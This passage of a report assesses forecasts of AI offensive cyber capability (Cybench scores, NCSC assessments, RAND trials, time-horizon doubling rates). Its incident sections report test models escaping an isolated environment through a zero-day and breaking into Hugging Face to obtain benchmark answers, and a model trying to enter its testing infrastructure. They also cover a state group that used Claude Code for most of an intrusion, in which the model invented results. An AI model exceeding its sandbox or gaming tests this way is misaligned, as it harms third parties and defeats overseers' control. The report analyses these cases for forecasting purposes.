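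Extending the trend would not have given the right answer either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 17.5%, and the updated version released in October scored 35%, a gain of 0.93 log-odds in four months. Continuing at that rate for another fourteen months gives 93%, which is 11 points too high. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and these two probably came from different set-ups. But a respondent who did this calculation would still have had a reason to doubt 62%.

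The other mistake was about publicity. Many respondents thought AI companies would prefer not to report a high score on a hacking test because it would attract unwelcome scrutiny, but Anthropic reported its scores. The worry was reasonable, because the survey asked about the best published score, which depended on one company's willingness to publish. If Anthropic had kept its results private, the question might have been resolved using the 55% at the top of the official leaderboard, and forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic, even though they had underestimated the technology.

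The organisers also gave respondents an outdated baseline. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) admit in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers' progress report from May, that they had told people the best score so far was 35%. They had not known that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If the median forecaster had added the same 1.11 log-odds to 45%, the forecast would have been 71%. By that estimate, the outdated baseline accounts for about 9 of the 20 points by which the forecast fell short. This assumes that people reasoned from the baseline they were given, which is plausible but hard to check, especially for those who just thought the puzzles looked difficult.

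The 35% baseline may have been too high as well as out of date. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for AI agents, ran the same October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Cybench once and got only 20%. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 17.5% on HAL and 35.9% when Anthropic allowed ten attempts. The older model's 35% therefore seems more likely to have come from several attempts or a better scaffold than from a single plain run. If so, the survey's baseline and outcome are not directly comparable. The gain from 20% to 82% is 2.90 log-odds, compared with 2.14 from 35%.

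OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and about two thirds of respondents answered after that. The organisers added o3's striking new programming and mathematics scores to the survey, but respondents had to infer from these what o3 meant for hacking. There was still no Cybench score for o3 by May, though OpenAI did later report results on its own collection of professional-level hacking puzzles, where o1 had solved 23% and o3 solved 58%. That gain of 1.53 log-odds from one model to the next was again more than the median respondent expected from the whole of 2025.

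According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, members of its staff did particularly well on the Cybench question. Three of those who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 overall. Their Cybench result might reflect a better understanding of hacking, or a general expectation of fast progress that happened to be right for this test. Two of the three did worst on the machine-learning problems, where they had predicted more progress than there was. Cotra, who came third overall, wrote that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better across the whole survey than those who expected them later.

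### From release dates to chatbot ratings to scores

Pimpale and colleagues predicted a Cybench score in two steps: they first predicted a model's chatbot rating, then used that rating to predict its score. They wanted a method that did not rely on anyone's impression of how hard the puzzles were.

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a player gains points for each win and more for beating a strong opponent. Pimpale and colleagues treated the rating as a rough measure of a model's general ability.

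First they fitted a straight line through the ratings of the leading models, meaning those that had beaten every earlier one:

Elo = c·t + d,

where t is the release date and c is the number of rating points that the frontier gains per unit of time. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, from rating to benchmark score, this time using all the models they had tested:

score = σ(e·Elo + f), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

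The numbers c, d, e and f are estimated from the data. The sigmoid keeps the prediction between 0% and 100%. The predicted score rises slowly with rating for weak models, quickly for middling ones, and slowly again for strong ones, which have few puzzles left to solve.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = (e·c)·t + (e·d + f).

The right-hand side is a straight line in time, so the method assumes that the log-odds of the best score rise by the same amount every year. The chatbot ratings help to estimate the line's slope, but it can't get steeper in later years.

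Pimpale and colleagues chose this method by comparing six methods on past data. They used 38 models that had both chatbot ratings and scores on six general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They divided the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, so 0.095 means predictions for leading models typically missed by about 9.5 percentage points.

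| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Combined benchmark score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The combined benchmark score is a single number that captures most of the variation between models across many tests. It did slightly better than the chatbot rating (Elo), but many of the newest models lacked the test results needed to calculate it. Companies had also mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they used in training. Release date and Elo were a sensible choice because they came second in the comparison and were available for nearly every model.

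The comparison was less reassuring about forecasts of hacking ability. None of the six tests involved an agent using tools to work through a problem. Some of the periods the methods had to predict were also only two months long, whereas the forecast for January 2026 was made eleven months ahead.

### Two forecasts for two levels of effort

Pimpale and colleagues knew that scaffolds affect scores, so they made a low forecast and a high one. For the low forecast, they ran 17 models on Cybench in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a way to run Python and a file editor. Each attempt could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high forecast, they added the best publicly reported results.

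The low forecast for January 2026 was a Cybench score of 55%, and the high one was 66%. The forecasters thought the two were so close because hardly anyone had yet worked on getting better Cybench scores. On a popular programming benchmark, which many teams had worked on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the forecasters' simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. The high forecast accounted only for elicitation that people had already done, so for Cybench it included little.

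Opus 4.5 scored 82%, 16 points (0.85 in log-odds) above the high forecast, and did so about two months early. That miss was nearly twice the typical error in the comparison on past data. The score was 27 points above the low forecast of 55%, but this is not a fair test of that forecast, because Anthropic gave its model a full set of standard security tools and several command lines at once. A fair test would need a 2025 model in the original simple scaffold.

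Under the same high forecast, the best score would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The first published score above 90% seems to be Opus 4.6's 93% in February 2026, ten months before the central estimate and about two months before the interval began.

This verdict depends a little on three of the 40 puzzles, which Anthropic did not run, citing infrastructure and timing. If Opus 4.6 had failed all three every time, its average over the full 40 would have been 86%. The average would have fallen below 90% only if it had solved them less than 53% of the time, which is possible but unlikely for a model that solved the other 37 so reliably. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of thirty attempts succeeds, Opus 4.6 would have scored at least 92.5% on the full 40, because it solved all 37 that it was given. No model on the official leaderboard had come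 close to 90%, but the newest entry there was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### Why the interval was too narrow

A 95% interval that starts two months too late is a serious failure, because it implies that an arrival that early had only a few per cent chance. The way Pimpale and colleagues made the interval helps to explain this. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data points, refitted the curves to each one and measured how much the predicted date varied. This technique, called the bootstrap, measures how much the forecast depends on which models happen to be in the data. It doesn't account for future models improving in ways that those models did not.

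Pimpale and colleagues warned in their abstract that their approach might be "too conservative" because it left out a new way of improving models. Almost all the models behind their forecasts had improved mainly through more and better training on text. OpenAI's o1 had just introduced another way, in which a model learns to reason at length and uses much more computing power while it works on a problem. The researchers considered that this might invalidate their predictions altogether, which they said would be a reason to expect faster progress.

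In their limitations, they named the likely error and said it would probably make their forecast too late, but they did not adjust the numbers for it. Their interval allowed more room for a late result than for an early one, so a reader who saw only the dates would have got the opposite impression.

The use of chatbot ratings may also have contributed to the miss. These ratings measure which answers people like, and a model that has learned to work through long sequences of commands may improve a lot on Cybench without people liking its chat answers much more. If training shifted towards that kind of work in 2025, the old relation between ratings and hacking scores would have given predictions that were too low, even with a perfect forecast of the ratings. The headline scores aren't enough to tell how much of the miss this explains. To find out, one would have to put the later models' ratings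 into the original formula and check whether the error came from forecasting the ratings or from converting them into hacking scores.

### The forecast that came close

In April 2025, Dean estimated that the best model at the leading US company had been able to score 40% in December 2024. He predicted 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026, using a logistic curve because benchmark scores often follow one. (The scores were a means to an end, namely an estimate of how long a hacking task AI could handle.)

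A logistic curve is also a straight line in log-odds, so Dean's numbers are easy to check. The odds of success are 2 to 3 at 40% and 4 to 1 at 80%, a sixfold increase in a year. Another sixfold increase makes them 24 to 1, or 96%. The curve never reaches 100%, so Dean presumably rounded the last figure up.

Dean's 80% is close to the 82% that Opus 4.5 scored, but the two figures measure different things. Dean was predicting the score of the best model inside a company, whether or not the public could use it, and he expected such models to be ahead of released ones. He also allowed ten submissions per puzzle, with the model told each time whether it was right. But he required the AI to cost no more than the wages of people who could do the same work. Anthropic's 82% was for a released model with a single attempt, and the system card includes no such limit on cost.

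More attempts would have raised the score. Sonnet 4.5 went from 60% with one attempt to 76.5% with ten, a gain of 0.77 log-odds. The same gain in log-odds would have taken Opus 4.5 to about 91%. This estimate is rough because a stronger model may fail its remaining puzzles on every attempt. An unreleased model might have done better still.

The cost limit probably would not have brought the figure back down much. The top runs on Princeton's leaderboard in early 2025 cost between $6 and $266 for the entire benchmark, so even the most expensive run cost less than $7 per puzzle. Ten attempts at that price would cost about $70, less than paying a professional team to work on a puzzle for several hours. The limit would matter mainly for puzzles that people solve in a few minutes, and models tend to solve those on the first try.

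Dean's forecast was therefore probably too low by his own rules, perhaps by about 0.9 log-odds. The survey median needs a similar correction. Dean helped organise the survey, and the prediction market that matched its question, Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, has nearly the same rules as his, with up to ten attempts and a limit at human cost. If the outcome is taken as 91%, the median of 62% was too low by about 1.8 log-odds instead of 1.03.

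Pimpale and colleagues expected nearly the same rate of progress as Dean. Their forecast rises from 66% in January 2026 to 90% that December, which is roughly 1.7 log-odds a year, and Dean's sixfold annual growth in the odds is 1.8. But extending their trend back to December 2024 gives about 24%, where Dean had 40%. That difference in starting score explains almost the whole gap between their 66% and Dean's 80%. The starting score depended on whether the forecaster allowed several attempts and assumed that a better, unreleased model existed.

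Both speeds were too slow. In the best available comparison on single attempts, Princeton measured 20% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Opus 4.5 scored 82% thirteen months later, a rise of about 2.7 log-odds a year. With ten attempts, Anthropic's scores for 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 imply a rise of about 3.0 a year. Neither figure is exact, because the first compares results from different set-ups and the second covers only seven months. But Dean seems to have come close partly because he started from a generous measurement and people now compare his forecast with a strict one. Those two differences roughly made up for his slope being too low.

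Hacking was also unusual among AI 2027's predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The group's forecast for Cybench, however, was about right or a little too low.

Its prediction for December 2026 appears to have come true early. In February, Opus 4.6 solved all 37 puzzles that Anthropic gave it, with thirty attempts, and by April two models were solving all 35 puzzles in a smaller set on every attempt. Dean's rules allowed ten attempts and included all 40 puzzles, so the February test allowed too many attempts and both tests used too few puzzles.

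## Official and expert judgements about real attacks, 2024 to 2026

Predictions about real attacks are usually made in words rather than scores, so whether they were right can depend on what a word like "advanced" means. The NCSC made two of the most careful official predictions, in January 2024 and May 2025.

### The NCSC's two assessments

UK intelligence assessments use a common yardstick that gives each probability phrase a percentage range. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. Events that the NCSC calls unlikely should therefore happen about three times in ten.

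In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly through more convincing fraudulent messages and faster sorting of stolen data. It expected AI to help less with the technical parts of an attack. AI was likely to make finding flaws and developing exploits more efficient, but for the time being this work would "continue to rely on human expertise".

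The NCSC also rated how much extra ability, or uplift, AI would give different attackers. For malware and exploits, it saw a realistic possibility of uplift for the most skilled state hackers, minimal uplift for capable criminal groups and smaller states, and moderate uplift, from a low base, for novices. For lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network), it expected minimal uplift for skilled attackers and none for novices. These ratings do not quite fit the accompanying text, in which the NCSC judged that any uplift in the technical areas would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable.

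The NCSC made these judgements assuming no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", by which it meant, for example, systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. It warned that a breakthrough could change the outlook for zero-day exploits.

By May 2025 the NCSC expected much more from AI in the technical parts of an attack. It wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the most significant development would highly likely be the use of AI to help find and exploit flaws.

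| Subject | January 2024, for the next two years | May 2025, for the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | AI "likely" to help, but human expertise still necessary | AI "highly likely" to improve zero-day work by skilled groups that can adapt or build models; "almost certainly" a help in exploiting known flaws |
| Novices | Significant uplift in deception, moderate uplift in malware and exploits, both from a low base | Uplift, from a low base, in opportunistic information gathering and disruption |
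| Whole attacks | More advanced uses of AI "unlikely" before 2025; no forecast about full automation | "Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are "unlikely" |

People are most likely to criticise the NCSC for its forecast about whole attacks, which covers only attacks that are fully automated, run from beginning to end, and advanced. The glossary defines none of these terms. The next sentence is blunter and gives no probability: "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." The NCSC also warned in the same document that technical surprise was likely.

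### The 2025 espionage campaign

Four months later, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

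Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude surveyed networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and approved important steps such as going from surveying a network to breaking in. In a shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

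Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts thought the tools were unsophisticated but considered the way the group coordinated them and the volume of work new.

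The campaign does not contradict the NCSC's May 2025 forecast. People authorised the break-ins, so the attack was not fully automated, and it is debatable whether an attack with ordinary tools counts as advanced. The NCSC had also predicted "human-machine teaming", which describes the campaign quite well. But the forecast said that skilled people would stay in the loop, and anyone who took that to mean they would still do most of the skilled work would have been badly misled.

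The campaign fell within the two years covered by the NCSC's 2024 assessment, and it is harder to reconcile with that forecast. The NCSC had expected AI to give even the most skilled states only minimal uplift in lateral movement, but in this campaign a state's hackers left most of that work to an AI. Even if the hackers could have done it by hand, the labour they saved should count as uplift, because the NCSC had expected uplift to come from making existing techniques more efficient. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the NCSC's rating for lateral movement was too low. Anthropic is the main source for what happened, and it can see only how people use its own models.

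### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks, and the test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a zero-day that let them reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity and Hugging Face stopped it, but the models obtained some answers.

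This attack comes much closer to what the NCSC had called unlikely. No person picked Hugging Face as a target or approved the steps. The attack began in a closed test environment and reached another company's database. It was also advanced by most standards, since it combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

In the NCSC's defence, it was forecasting what states and criminals would do. This incident involved neither, and attackers could not get hold of the unreleased model. Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing the models as having "gone rogue". They blame the people who turned off safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and argue that the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it is no reason to think less of the models' hacking ability.

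The incident is therefore evidence against the forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Even an undisputed case wouldn't do that, because the NCSC's "unlikely" allowed a chance of about three in ten. The incident is stronger evidence against the claim that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", because that claim was made without a probability and the models managed without a skilled person directing them. Meta had a similar incident to OpenAI's, disclosing in August that its AI had hacked another company.

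Until shortly before then, the NCSC's own testing had seemed to support its caution. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agency reported in March 2026 that no public model had completed the agency's simulated attack on a large company's network. The best model got through more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt, and did badly in phases such as reverse engineering.

But the same results showed that the gap was closing quickly. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, a doubling about every seven months. It was already past halfway, so finishing the attack would take less than one more doubling. If that rate held, a public model would complete the whole attack by about the autumn of 2026, unless the remaining steps were much harder than the earlier ones.

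NCSC officials became more worried in 2026. Richard Horne, who leads the agency, warned that frontier AI was already helping adversaries find and exploit flaws at scale, according to The Record. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a speech at the defence think tank, reports the agency's forecast that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. The forecast is about a narrower and more damaging event than Horne's warning, though it sounds milder.

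### RAND's trial and its retest

Neither case shows how much AI helps a novice, because the espionage group was skilled and well funded, and no user directed the Hugging Face models. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

A randomised controlled trial between September 2025 and January 2026 gave half of its 157 participants access to AI. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of challenges making up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, taking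 control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

The AI group did not do significantly better overall. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think this help gave novices enough basic skill and motivation to carry on.

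AI may have made a difference even though the result was not significant. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and roughly half of these novices completed the chain. The 95% margin of error on the difference in completion rates would be about 22 percentage points, so a real uplift of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance.

Refusals may also have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. A determined attacker would face the same refusals, so it makes sense to include them in a study of misuse, but they make the trial a poor measure of what the models could do.

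RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, without human participants. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

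They did this retest in April 2026, before RAND published the original trial on 28 May, so the trial no longer described current AI when it came out.

The trial could not have revealed what happened in April, partly because it tested older models and partly because its participants used AI as a chatbot. They had to understand its advice, type the commands, notice what went wrong and describe the problem to the model. Claude Code could run commands and see the results itself. When the person's own skill limits the outcome, a model's ability may rise a great deal before anyone's completion rate changes.

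RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so the two studies do not show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Claude Code was available well before the trial. Palisade Research had entered it in hacking competitions in March 2025, and the espionage group was using it the month the trial began. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges would show how much of the improvement was already possible then. Giving the newer models to new participants as chatbots would show how much the change of model contributed.

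The title of the second study somewhat overstates the evidence. No novice took part, and someone who has never used a command line may struggle to install Claude Code or to notice a stuck process. In one case a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target, so its solution was not wholly independent. The targets also had no active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the NCSC's description of novices using AI for opportunistic information gathering and disruption looks too modest, given that an agent can exploit a practice system for a few dollars.

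### OpenAI's rating, from Low to Critical

Since 2023, OpenAI has rated the cybersecurity risk of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which originally had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The rating was low when the AI Digest survey opened in late 2024. It rose in 2025, which the median respondent had given a 60% chance.

Epoch AI also reports that the survey's median respondent gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised both. If the three events had been independent, the chance of all three would have been 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30, or about 12%. This is only weak evidence that respondents expected too little, because one company made all three decisions and a general advance in its models could have caused them together.

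The survey asked about a single step up in the rating, which kept rising. OpenAI first treated a model as high risk for cybersecurity in February 2026. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a comparison of the AI 2027 scenario with events, identifies the model as GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI declared its model Astra critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating had gone from the lowest level to the highest in less than two years, although OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and may have changed what the levels mean.

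A model reaches the critical level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The second condition is close to what the NCSC had called unlikely, but OpenAI's explanation of the rating matches the first. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. Concluding from these two examples that it can do the same in "many" systems takes some judgement. The rating is strong evidence that AI can develop exploits without step-by-step help, but weaker evidence that it can carry out a whole attack against alert defenders.

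### AI 2027's date for mass hacking

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains a prediction about real hacking as well as the Cybench forecast. In its scenario, the leading company has a model that is "a good hacker" in late 2025. In February 2027 the company shows the government a successor, Agent-2, which is only a little worse than the best human hackers. Thousands of copies can search for weaknesses and exploit them faster than defenders can respond.

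People often compare Agent-2, from the AI 2027 scenario, with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-days by April 2026, ten months before the scenario's date. If the prediction is that AI will find many serious flaws, it came true early, even though progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 was slower than predicted.

The match is only partial, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote about "weaknesses", which need not be zero-days, so they never gave a date for the discovery of many zero-days. They also described exploitation that outpaces defenders. Finding many flaws does not establish that, particularly when the developer restricts access to the model and reports the flaws so that maintainers can fix them. That part of the scenario remains open until its date arrives.

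### Was the break-in foreseeable?

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that nobody should have been surprised by the models' ability to carry out the attack. The details would have been hard to predict, but several independent tests had shown the necessary skills. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a job it thought would take human experts several working days. The testing company Irregular had seen Sol find zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. AISI had also described a model that responded to an impossible task by trying to get into the testing infrastructure.

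Epoch AI's argument is convincing about what an informed person could have known in early July 2026, but it does not show that anyone could have known it in 2025. The results it cites come from 2026 models, and Mythos and Sol score far above the earlier trend on its own index. Someone who had extended that trend would have expected weaker models.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on a small token budget. By a rough calculation, ten months of growth at that rate gives about 38 minutes in July 2026. AISI later found that a much larger budget could lengthen a frontier model's horizon about sevenfold, which would make it about four and a half hours. AISI's best-known simulated company network takes a human expert about 20 hours. The trend did not rule out a break-in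 by summer 2026, since a single success doesn't require 80% reliability, but it gave little reason to expect one.

Some people did expect AI hacking to become dangerous soon. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* said that AI agents already rivalled elite human hackers and that a tipping point was near. This probably overstated what AI could do that autumn. Claude had solved nothing in that year's DEF CON qualifying round, and the espionage group was still weeding out passwords the AI had invented. The warning was a better guide to the next twelve months than the trend line, although it gave no date or probability by which to score it.

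Benchmarks of hacking skill also don't measure much of what happened in July. The models had to be able to break into Hugging Face, but they also had to attempt it, and OpenAI's containment had to fail. OpenAI knew its models' scores and still believed it was testing them in a highly isolated environment.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test for the missing part, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placing decoy targets in the surrounding systems. Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. If OpenAI had run such a test on Sol before July, it would have had a more specific warning than any hacking score could give.

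## Doubling times revised between 2025 and 2026

The trend line that gave little warning of the Hugging Face break-in was based on AISI's November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and in April two new models did far better than even the faster trend implied. Other researchers using much the same method got estimates from 5 months to almost 10. The estimates differ mainly because testers make different choices when they fit a time horizon.

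### Fitting a time horizon

METR developed the method for software engineering. The curve that testers fit to a model's results is logistic. If t is the human time for a task and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a · (log₂ h − log₂ t).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, and a is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Testers estimate a and h from the data.

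Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an a of 0.69, which means that its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

| Task length | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it's a bad idea to compare one group's 50% figure with another's 80% figure.

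Now suppose a better model comes out a year later with an 80% horizon of 60 minutes. The horizon has grown fourfold, or two doublings in twelve months, so the doubling time is six months. With more than two models, testers plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fit a straight line, usually through only the models that were the best when released.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's method, relates it to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. Exam designers estimate a question's difficulty from the students' answers. METR instead uses the time humans take to complete a task, so people can understand the result without knowing the test, but any error in those times carries over into the time horizon.

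Some of these errors don't affect the doubling time. For example, if every human time is half its true value, every horizon is also halved, and the growth rate is unchanged. The doubling time is wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks, because older models' horizons depend mostly on the short tasks and newer models' horizons mostly on the long ones.

### Peters's hobby project

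Peters (2025) applied the method to hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he called a rough research note. He is a software engineer and paid for the tests himself. He combined five collections with 552 tasks in all. Of these, 362 were command-line exercises that take an expert between a second and four minutes, and the rest were puzzles from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Each model tried each task once and could use its tools at most 15 times on an InterCode-CTF puzzle and 25 times on the harder puzzles.

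The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months. The trend line fitted the data well, but it was based on only seven points, starting with GPT-2 in 2019, with none between March 2022 and June 2024. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 but believed it was no longer publicly available.

The early end of the trend line is especially doubtful. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had been doubling every five months, it would have been about three hundredths of a second in November 2019, the release date Peters used for GPT-2, which is shorter than any task in the collection. Peters also assumed, reasonably, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have failed every CTF puzzle, so their horizons depend entirely on the command-line exercises.

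The human completion times were the other weakness. Only Cybench had recorded times, and those were from the fastest team in each contest. Peters estimated most of the rest with help from an AI model, using Cybench puzzles as reference points for the other CTF puzzles. A reader objected that the fastest team's time is shorter than a typical expert's, and Peters agreed that this might largely explain why his horizon was only a tenth of METR's figure for software. The command-line exercises did not use these reference points, so the short times probably lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, which would make the doubling time too long. The limit on tool use probably had the same effect, because stronger models would have gained more from commands beyond the 25th. Memorised solutions may have had the opposite effect.

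Even the extrapolation was too slow. Peters wrote that a six-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. At five months per doubling, the horizon would reach 168 hours in about four and a half years, and a 40-hour working week in about three and a half.

### Lyptus Research's professional baselines

In late 2025, Peters and Jack Payne announced a bigger study with repeated runs, tasks based on real vulnerabilities, and time estimates from a paid security expert. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a study in 2026 for which ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take people. It covered 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, according to a summary of *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter.

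The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's doubling times as 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had one of 3.1 hours. According to *Import AI 452*, the two models were above both trend lines.

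Peters and Lyptus both started their trend lines in 2019 and used the same basic method, but Peters found a doubling time of five months and Lyptus found almost ten. Peters's figure is close to most later estimates for recent models. This looks partly like luck, since Lyptus had better data on how long the tasks take humans and found the slower rate for the period Peters covered.

Their horizons differ even more than their doubling times. Extending Peters's trend from June 2025 to February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, gives 18 minutes, and Lyptus measured more than ten times that. Some of the difference may be faster progress, but much of it presumably comes from the new tasks, the longer human times and the looser limits on each attempt. At a doubling every five months, a starting point ten times too low would make a forecast about 17 months late, even if its doubling time were exactly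 right.

### From 8 months to 4.7

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. The horizon had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, with task lengths based on experts' estimates. AISI called eight months "an estimated upper bound", so it already thought the horizon might be doubling faster. It also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

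The February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon, with 2.5 million tokens per task. It covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 appeared, and that starting date probably affects the estimate a lot. The threshold seems to matter little, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%.

Doubling times have also shortened in other data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's figures for software, which show a doubling every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. The 95% confidence intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not quite overlap.

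| Source | Models covered | Tasks | Human times | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 552 | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | AISI's own suite | Expert estimates | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | AISI's own suite | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
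| Lyptus, 2026, in The Decoder | Since 2019 | 291 | Ten professionals involved | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026, in The Decoder | Since 2024 | 291 | Ten professionals involved | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR (software), in *Efficiency vs Capability* | 2019 to 2025 | METR's own suite | Timed attempts | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| METR (software), in *Efficiency vs Capability* | Since 2023 | METR's own suite | Timed attempts | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |

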